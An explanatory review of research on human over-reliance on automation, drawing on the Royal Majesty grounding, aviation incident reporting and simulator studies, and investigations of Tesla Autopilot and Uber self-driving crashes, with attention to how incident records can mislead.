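# Over-reliance on automated systems: what research on reported incidents has found

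## What over-reliance is and how incidents come to be recorded

Over-reliance on automation occurs when a person accepts wrong output from an automated system or gives the system a task it should not have. Psychologists and engineers study it in laboratories and through incident reports, which are written accounts of single events in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. One of the fullest accounts concerns the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 after its crew followed a wrong satellite position for more than a day.

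The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. Within an hour or so, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver, which takes positions from satellites, had pulled away from its connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering by these estimates while an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off its track. At 22:25 the next evening, the ship struck a shoal about 17 nautical miles west of its intended route. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

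The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters, though they knew what the letters meant. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. They also relied on an alarm in the autopilot, which was supposed to sound when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same speed and compass inputs, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

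In the last few hours, other evidence began to contradict the map display. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck far to the west, but glare on the water kept him from seeing it, and the display seemed to make a visual check unnecessary. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the master he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported to him a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display". It listed their over-reliance first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the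 design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs.

### Behaviour, attitude and error

The definition of over-reliance that opens this section is close to the one that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier research. The Royal Majesty's officers meet both parts of this definition because they accepted a wrong position and relied on the position alarm to check the GPS, which the alarm could not do. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation, but still judged it inappropriate to rely on the alarm alone.

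Over-reliance is a behaviour and differs from trust, which is a feeling. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour, so a person may trust a system and not use it, or use it without much trust. In an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka gave students a simulated flying task and a computer aid, and told them that the aid could be wrong but their gauges never were. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet on six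 occasions when the aid contradicted the accurate gauges or map, they followed it 3.92 times on average. An investigator needs to know what a driver or doctor did, and learns less than it seems from reading that they "trusted the machine", because that trust is usually inferred from their actions.

One tendency behind over-reliance is automation bias, which means favouring a system's output over other available evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that it leads to. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, without checking it or despite contrary signs. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The officers of the Royal Majesty made an omission error when they missed the loss of satellite data because the alarm they depended on never sounded. The second officer made a commission error by continuing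 on the displayed track while lookouts reported lights that did not belong there. This is also the clearest instance of automation bias in the case.

Automation complacency, which means watching a system less closely than one should because it usually works, is harder to show. The NTSB observed that the GPS had performed well for three and a half years and that the officers "may have believed" they did not need a second source of position. That explanation is plausible, though researchers dispute whether complacency should count as a cause of accidents. The case contains no clear example of under-reliance, which means ignoring or switching off a system whose output was right. Lee and See give an example from industry, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

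In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley placed these behaviours within a wider scheme. They define use as a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, misuse as over-reliance, and disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped. Misuse in this sense doesn't imply bad intent. They attribute disuse mainly to false alarms. Designers who set an alarm's sensitivity often forget how rare the fault is. In a hypothetical case, if a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off wrongly in 1% of the other checks, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and people will stop responding to them.

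Their fourth term, abuse, describes a failure by designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who remain, who are left with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. On the Royal Majesty, the maker of the GPS receiver had programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning, but the maker of the autopilot had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The installer had not used the receiver's connection for a louder external alarm. An account of the grounding that mentions only the officers' over-reliance is accurate, but it leaves out the conditions that made their error easy.

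### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published twelve years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described those conditions. She considers a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

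Automation makes a person less able both to monitor a process and to take it over. Manual skill deteriorates without practice, so an expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge that a person seldom uses also becomes hard to recall. Someone in continuous control has an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. A person who has been monitoring and must suddenly take over lacks that picture, when something is already wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.

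Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm is not working properly. Managers may require operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty are a very similar case, since the officers apparently copied the coordinates from a screen that also displayed the warning letters.

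Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process plants, and the paper argues from other people's experiments rather than measuring how often such failures happen. It concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, with no simulator and no test, and the NTSB concluded that he probably had very little experience of recognising a malfunction. Bainbridge's reasoning also applies to any form of human oversight, in which a person is responsible for checking a system and overruling it when needed. Appointing that person does not by itself give them the skill, information or attention the job requires.

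### Five routes into the record

Whether an episode of over-reliance is recorded depends on who decides to write it down. The most private route is the voluntary confidential report. A pilot who notices late that an autopilot was in the wrong mode can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for US aviation. The person involved decides whether to file a report, and can often describe what they expected, looked at and did in more detail than anyone else could. However, the staff who receive the report can seldom check it against instrument data. People also cannot report errors they never discovered, which matters a good deal for omission errors.

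When reporting is mandatory, a regulator decides in advance which events must be reported, and a company or a responsible individual applies that rule. US regulations required those in charge of the Royal Majesty to notify the Coast Guard of an unintended grounding. The Coast Guard first learned of the grounding from a passenger with a mobile phone, and called the ship 45 minutes after it struck. The master testified that he had been about to call. Carmakers and medical device manufacturers also have reporting duties in the United States, though they were often not present at the events they report. A crash, an injury or a malfunction usually triggers such a report, so the first notification may show that a system was running but reveal almost nothing about whether anyone was checking it.

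Formal investigations yield far more information. A public agency opens one by choice or because the law requires it, and its staff can question witnesses, examine equipment and recover data. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB used an automatic record of the ship's course and speed to determine, to within minutes, when satellite data was lost. Physical inspection showed that the ship's depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

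Investigators could also check the officers' testimony against other evidence. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land, and found the two positions about a mile apart. But Loran-C showed the correct position at the grounding site, and nothing suggested that it had failed earlier. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks. The record still had gaps. A fishing boat had tried to radio a cruise ship that evening, but the NTSB learned of this only after the accident hearing, where nobody had asked the second officer whether he was listening to that channel. The cruise line released him after the accident, and he was no longer available in the United States.

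Courts and public inquiries examine an event only if someone sues or prosecutes, or if a government orders an inquiry. They can compel evidence, but a judge needs to settle only the facts that decide the legal question. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief containing six cases that a large language model, a system that generates text, had invented. The brief proves that the lawyers passed on a wrong output. The main evidence of what they checked beforehand, and why they stopped there, is their own explanations, which they gave when they faced possible penalties.

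In the remaining route, a journalist or editor decides that an event is news, and then the keepers of an incident database, a maintained collection of incident reports with rules for what it admits, decide whether the story qualifies. The keepers generally know only what the journalist knew. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries from one such collection, the AI Incident Database, for over-reliance, counting cases in which people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. That label depends on how well someone checked the AI, and a news story about the resulting harm may not include this information. A story's emphasis can also affect how an incident is classified. The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding* opens with the antenna fault, and a coder who worked from its headline could reasonably file the accident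 under equipment failure. Details can also change in retelling, even in scholarly work. Lee and See report that the ship was off course for 24 hours, while the NTSB reports more than 34.

These routes overlap, and the Royal Majesty case was recorded through at least three of them: the Coast Guard's reporting rules, a formal investigation and the press. Few events are so well documented. To establish over-reliance, a record has to show that the system's output was wrong, that the person acted on it or let it stand, and that they had the means to catch the error. The NTSB could show all of this because it could compare logs, instruments and sworn testimony. But it also knew how the voyage had ended, and that knowledge can make an error look more obvious than it was (hindsight bias).

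Such cases are even harder to count. About 200 bridge systems of this type were in service at the time, and if a crew noticed a bad position and corrected it, the NTSB would have had no grounding to investigate. Some events are therefore more likely than others to be recorded (selection bias), and the records may not show how much people used the system (exposure). Bainbridge encountered a version of this problem in 1983. People who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish the figures because some kinds of error may be reported more readily than others and the origin of an error is open to dispute.

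## Pilots' confidential reports and aviation accident investigations

Aviation has two large bodies of evidence on over-reliance: pilots' confidential reports of errors that did not lead to accidents, and official investigations of accidents. The two hardly overlap. Under US rules, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not take accident reports, and NASA forwards any that arrive to the authorities with the sender's name still on them.

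### How the ASRS works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) replaced a programme that had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but United did not share the lesson outside the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the original programme in May 1975. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a regulator could not be the recipient of the reports. NASA could receive them because it had no power to regulate or punish anyone, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. It took over in April 1976.

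Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews can all send reports to NASA. In 2023 they sent 106,087. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA may not ask who wrote a report. The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and suspends no licence if the violation was inadvertent; if it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unfit to hold the licence; if the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and if the person sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

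These conditions probably affect what people report. The waiver most benefits a pilot who has broken a rule, for instance by straying from an assigned altitude. A pilot who relied on a wrong display for ten minutes but broke no rule has less reason to report it.

Two analysts read every report within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, merge reports of the same event into one record and then choose which records to analyse in full. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, under 20% of reports reach the public database. NASA (2017) lists the kinds of event that always get full analysis: near mid-air collisions, flight towards terrain, critical equipment problems, critical conflicts on the ground and loss of control. These categories describe what happened to the aircraft rather than what the pilot was relying on, so a report about a misread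 autopilot is guaranteed full analysis only if the aircraft also got into one of these situations.

Analysts assign codes from a fixed list to each record they select, and they may telephone the reporter for clarification. A colleague checks the coding. NASA then returns the strip of paper with the reporter's name and destroys the original report. This protects the reporter, but it also means that researchers can't contact the pilot years later to ask about details such as where the pilot was looking.

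NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports and cannot confirm their details, and that the number of reports mentioning a problem does not show how common it is. A count gives only the minimum number of events, provided the reports are truthful and describe separate events. This limits studies that use the database. NASA's *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* used 200 reports filed between 1992 and 1996 and excluded any that did not fit its categories of poor monitoring. Such a set can show how monitoring fails, but it includes no crews who monitored just as poorly and had an uneventful flight.

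### Automation bias in reports and in the simulator

In 1994, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and a colleague searched the ASRS for incidents in which they suspected over-reliance on automation. They judged that 77% of these incidents involved a probable lapse of vigilance, which they inferred from what pilots chose to write. The figure gives a reason to think that these pilots were not checking, but because the researchers had selected incidents for likely over-reliance, it doesn't measure how often pilots in general fail to check.

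Simulator experiments can supply what the reports lack, because the experimenter knows the correct action and what every instrument showed. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots complied, although other cockpit indications contradicted the advice. Of those using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake without any automated advice, so the automated checklist accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points. An accident board investigating one such shutdown could not tell whether the crew would have made the error anyway.

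In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Requiring pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to make them check more carefully. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of this requirement did double-check more and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not set out to test this pattern. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more susceptible to omission errors.

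When the pilots in the experiment explained their decisions afterwards, some remembered indications that had never appeared but that they would have expected if the automation had been right. The experimenters could detect these errors because they controlled the instruments, but NASA's analysts cannot detect them in ASRS reports. A pilot who writes up an incident several days later may in good faith describe a cross-check that did not happen, and the report will then understate how far the pilot relied on the automation.

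Automation bias requires that other evidence was available, so a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction with nothing to check it against has been misled rather than shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never looked at the contrary evidence, which they see as negligence, from people who saw it and followed the system anyway, which they see as deference to the machine. An instrument recording can establish that the evidence was on display, but usually only the pilot can say whether anyone took it in, so it is worth continuing to collect pilots' accounts despite their faults.

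### Accidents beside ordinary flights

Funk and colleagues (1999) compiled a long list of problems that people had blamed on flight deck automation. To offset the weaknesses of any single source, they gathered evidence for and against each problem from accident reports, incident reports, surveys and experiments. Pilots' overconfidence in automation was among the problems with substantial support. A tally like this is more convincing than a count of incidents because its sources have different weaknesses, but it is still biased towards problems that many people have looked for.

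The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) added the missing comparison with flights on which nothing went wrong. The group included the FAA, Boeing, Airbus, airlines, the pilots' union and university researchers. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide since 1996, along with 734 ASRS reports from 2001 to 2007, and compared these with summary data from 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit. Members coded each accident and incident with a standard form but did not reinvestigate them, so their figures depend on what the original boards and reporters concluded.

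The group found that in roughly a quarter of the 26 accidents (six or seven), pilots were overconfident in automated systems and in some cases reluctant to intervene. Pilots made errors in selecting an autopilot mode in 27% of the accidents, and errors in flying by hand in over 60%. In more than half, pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning too far removed from the flying to be ready to take over.

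Reduced awareness of the aircraft's situation also appeared in more than half, but this figure combines an observation about the crew with a theory about the cause. The full description of the category begins "Reliance on automation reduces pilots' awareness", so a coder who ticks it because a crew had lost track of their altitude also records, perhaps unintentionally, that reliance on automation was the reason.

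The data from normal flights are most clearly useful for understanding equipment malfunctions. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents, but observers also recorded them on 20% of normal flights, where crews routinely deal with them. They appeared in more than half of the major incidents, in which crews mostly kept a bad situation from becoming an accident. This pattern could not have been found from the accidents alone. Overconfidence is harder to compare because observers cannot see it as they can see a failed pump. It was a factor in a quarter of the accidents, which may be far above the usual level among pilots or not above it at all.

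Observers' notes did provide useful evidence about autopilot modes. The group analysed over 2,200 accounts of flights on which observers had rated the crew's use of automation as either poor to marginal or outstanding. The way pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the low ratings in the busy phases after take-off and before landing. Crews could still become confused even when they correctly called out and cross-checked each mode. Those who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what the aircraft would do once they selected a mode. Investigators therefore can't rule out over-reliance just because a crew carried out every required check, since the crew may still have accepted a flight path they didn't understand.

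Crews sometimes gave the automation a task it should not have had. In October 2004 the crew of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb even if the aircraft loses speed. The aircraft reached that altitude with dangerously little energy and later crashed near Jefferson City, Missouri. The NTSB called this a "misuse of automation". The working group cites the accident as an example of pilots not knowing enough about how a mode behaves at high altitude, which makes it a failure of training as much as of vigilance.

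Pilots also told the group that some of them lacked confidence in their manual flying and felt more comfortable leaving a difficult situation to the automation, and that some airlines had policies of using it. Both explanations are consistent with Bainbridge's argument that skills decline without practice. Almost every organisation the group interviewed raised concerns about a possible decline, but few had direct evidence because airlines do not usually collect data on manual skill. The mechanism is plausible, but the accident record alone does not show how much it contributes.

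### Boeing, Airbus and the limits on a pilot's authority

How much a pilot can rely on automation, and what happens when that reliance is misplaced, depends partly on the manufacturer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Airbus and Boeing, which build nearly all large Western airliners. Airbus sets hard limits, so its flight controls block commands that would overstress the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing sets soft limits, which warn pilots approaching the same boundary but let them override it. Airbus pilots can therefore rely on the protection, while Boeing pilots have final authority but need to know what the automation is doing to use it well.

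The Airbus approach has a drawback when the automation switches off. In June 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 produced inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and did not recover. Kahn and colleagues blame a mixture of human error and a confusing flurry of alerts, and report a concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on them. But the crew failed to act on a correct stall warning, which by itself is closer to under-reliance than to accepting a wrong output. Any over-reliance developed earlier, over years of flying aircraft that seldom let a pilot get near a stall.

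The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit the idea of over-reliance on automation even less well. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down to prevent a stall, and had not explained it properly to pilots. The crews struggled against the software rather than trusting it too much. The NTSB found that pilots in the two crashes and a related near-accident had not responded as Boeing assumed they would when it judged how hazardous a fault would be. If there was over-reliance, it was Boeing's reliance on the pilots. Parasuraman and Riley's term for such failures by designers, "abuse", describes the case better.

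So a coder who classified all three crashes as over-reliance because they involved automation would be wrong about at least two of them. The cases also do not show that either philosophy is safer. Kahn and colleagues offer case studies, not accident rates, and regard both approaches as effective when manufacturers apply them consistently. The working group also reports that one hard limit, the protection against stalling, "played a positive role" on US Airways Flight 1549, the Airbus that landed on the Hudson River in 2009.

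### Whether a report can show complacency

NASA's analysts defined complacency in the reporting system's first year as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that a system is in a satisfactory state. An analyst reading about a missed warning cannot observe the pilot's self-satisfaction, and the missed warning is often the only sign of it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued that a missed warning is not good evidence of complacency. A pilot has many things to watch and can look at only one at a time, so it makes sense to look less often at whatever rarely fails. Suppose the best possible schedule has a pilot check a certain display once a minute, and a fault shows there for ten seconds. The pilot will miss it five times out of six while doing everything right. To demonstrate complacency, an investigator would need to show that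 the pilot looked less often than a pilot with those duties should have.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected to the concept of complacency itself. They called it a "folk model", a popular explanation that renames an event without breaking it down into anything measurable. The reasoning is circular because an investigator calls a crew's failure to check the autopilot "complacency", then gives complacency as the reason the crew did not check. The explanation also fits every missed failure equally well, so no finding could count against it.

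Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treated complacency as a matter of where people direct their attention. They drew on experiments in which people supervised an automated task while doing others by hand. Participants missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. The effect appeared in both novices and experts when the manual tasks competed for their attention. Researchers can measure attention separately from missed failures, by tracking eye movements or recording which information people call up, so they do not have to infer complacency from the same missed failures it is meant to explain.

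Their account still partly relies on a state of mind that has to be inferred, since Jovchevski and colleagues quote them as describing both complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust". Later work, mainly in medical settings, has also found automation bias in people with only one task, so competition for attention cannot fully explain it.

The experiments show that people watch reliable automation less closely, so Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of relabelling does not hold where researchers have measured this directly. It is a strong objection to an incident report in which the missed failure is the only evidence. Moray and Inagaki's point still applies to nearly all reports, because a pilot's narrative almost never records how often the pilot looked at a display, let alone how often would have been enough. The working group came to a similar view of accident reports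 on practical grounds, concluding that intentions, decisions and the use of automated systems usually cannot be reconstructed with much confidence.

Investigators can do more than guess at complacency when they have evidence of what a crew did before anything failed. If recordings show that the crew had skipped a required cross-check on every leg that week, the case for complacency does not depend on how the last flight ended. Without such evidence, investigators can conclude only that the crew did not detect the failure.

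### Reading the reports with language models

The working group read 734 ASRS reports and noted how much labour and expertise this takes. A language model can process the whole archive. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System Using Large Language Models* (Matthews, 2025) used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to search 254,126 narratives from 1988 to 2024 for things that people had done well, under four headings: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. The model extracted 146,517 examples of responding, 48,359 of monitoring and only 244 of anticipating.

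That last number may be misleading, because anticipation was what kept crews out of trouble with autopilot modes in the 2013 cockpit observations. Pilots may seldom mention it when they write about an incident, or the model may not have recognised it. Matthews aimed to demonstrate a method, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The accuracy of automated coding has been measured on accident reports, and it varies greatly with the scoring method. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained to assign codes from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a standard scheme that covers pilots' errors and the conditions and organisational failings behind them. The model reproduced the full set of reference codes for 18% of reports, while its partial-match score was 88%. Partial matching could be adequate for a safety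 office that wants to pull out a few hundred relevant reports for a person to read, but the full-match figure is the relevant one for publishing percentages of causes.

Human readers do not agree perfectly either. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three people judged whether aviation narratives contained any human factor. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.772 (kappa allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), but the question was fairly easy. Deciding whether a pilot over-relied on automation is harder, since the reader must also judge what the pilot could have known and whether it was reasonable to check.

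## Crash reports from partly automated cars

Partly automated cars log steering, braking and warnings, and a few have a camera pointing at the driver. US investigators can therefore often compare, second by second, what a driver did with what the driving conditions required. The logs are better evidence of behaviour than pilots' recollections in their reports, though they do not show what the driver was thinking.

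SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane.

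Staying attentive is harder when supervising such a car than when driving it. Someone who is steering has to watch the road or the car will soon leave its lane, but a supervisor can look away for a long time without consequence. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies to drivers as well as plant operators, and drivers have less preparation. Kahn and colleagues point out that many get driver assistance because they bought a newer car, and learn about changes from software update notes. They also quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in 2016 and missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Because he did not crash, these lapses would not have appeared in an incident database.

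### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, and the car's driver died. The truck driver had failed to give way when turning left across the car's path. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the car's 41-minute trip from data on its memory card.

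Autopilot was on for 37 of those minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. Nobody observed his hands directly; the sensor measured turning force on the wheel, and the NTSB notes that the weight of a driver's hands was enough to register. The car displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times and went on to sound a chime six of those times, but it never reached the second, louder chime. A driver could restart the sequence by touching the wheel. The car once went nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting the driver's hands.

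The driver's last action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph. He did not brake or steer after that. The road was straight and the weather clear, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The car did not react either. Tesla had designed its automatic braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the system did not identify a truck crossing from the side.

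The log shows how the driver used Autopilot for over half an hour before the truck appeared, so the case for over-reliance does not depend only on how the trip ended. Without the log, investigators would have known little more than that he failed to brake. He had also used Autopilot on roads with junctions and driveways, although the owner's manual limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads". Using it there would count as over-reliance in the sense of giving a system a task it should not have. But the software did not prevent this, and Christopher Hart, a member of the board, said that the road where he crashed was arguably a highway.

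The log does not show where the driver was looking. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. It said it could not determine why he was inattentive, yet its statement of probable cause refers to "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". His pattern of use is good evidence that he relied on Autopilot too much in general. One can reasonably infer that this also explains his behavior in the last ten seconds, but the log cannot confirm it.

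Kahn and colleagues write that investigations found the driver had been watching a movie, but the NTSB report does not support this. An article in the AI Incident Database describes reports that he was watching a Harry Potter film as apparently unfounded. Anyone who relied on the movie story to code the crash would record a more flagrant case of over-reliance than the evidence supports.

Investigators also depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the log with its own software, because no commercial tool could read the data. The NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

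### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a system to do all the driving on mapped routes, and during tests an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the system's log and video of the operator's face, which the table combines.

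| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no path that crosses the car's | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
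| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

Whenever Uber's system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking because it worried about false alarms, which left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

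She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet displayed the route, and her job required her to note unusual events on it. Its data showed that she had made no entries, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Investigators would probably have recorded a work task as the distraction if they had had only her account.

The video also showed that the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone while the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break and caused no harm. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

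The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The video leaves little doubt that she was not watching the road, but it is less certain that automation was the reason, because people also use phones in cars with no automation. The NTSB relied on research showing that people monitor reliable systems less closely. Comparing her glances with those she made while driving manually would have tested the explanation more directly.

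Uber had also removed other safeguards. About five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because of possible radar interference. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB listed the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The website Visual Expert criticises this ranking for blaming the operator.

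Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, into the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. Unlike the Williston car, which had failed to react to something outside it, this one steered the wrong way itself, and the driver did not correct it. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes his lack of response to both over-reliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a game on his phone, but does not separate their effects.

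### The Autopilot investigation

Investigating a single crash can show how a driver came to over-rely on a car, but not whether many crashes happen the same way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has examined far more crashes. After the Williston crash, it investigated whether Tesla's systems had worked as designed. It closed that investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, but noted that this did not rule out a defect.

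NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier accidents. When it expanded the investigation in June 2022, under the number EA22-002, it also set out a broader idea of a defect. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA argues that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable, so a system could work as its engineers intended and still be defective.

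NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes that the agency had reviewed by the end of August 2023. In each, someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Staff studied video, data logs and other records in detail for 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. For 510 later crashes they relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. Where video or logs were missing, staff rated their confidence in the assessment according to what material Tesla said it had.

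The main analysis excluded 489 of the 956 crashes. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of these, the evidence was inconclusive in 131, and Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash in 81. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, and 37 were classed as "other".

The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver had apparently turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted off the road with nobody steering. Pilots can make a similar mistake about which autopilot mode is active.

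The evidence about attention comes mainly from the frontal crashes. The detailed set included 143 of these, and 109 had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. So it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, a little over half.

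The agency could establish what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. These percentages describe only drivers who crashed, not Autopilot drivers in general. A driver who looks up and brakes four seconds early will usually avoid the obstacle and never enter the data, so a sample of frontal crashes is bound to contain many late reactions. The analysis also has no comparable figures for crashes during manual driving.

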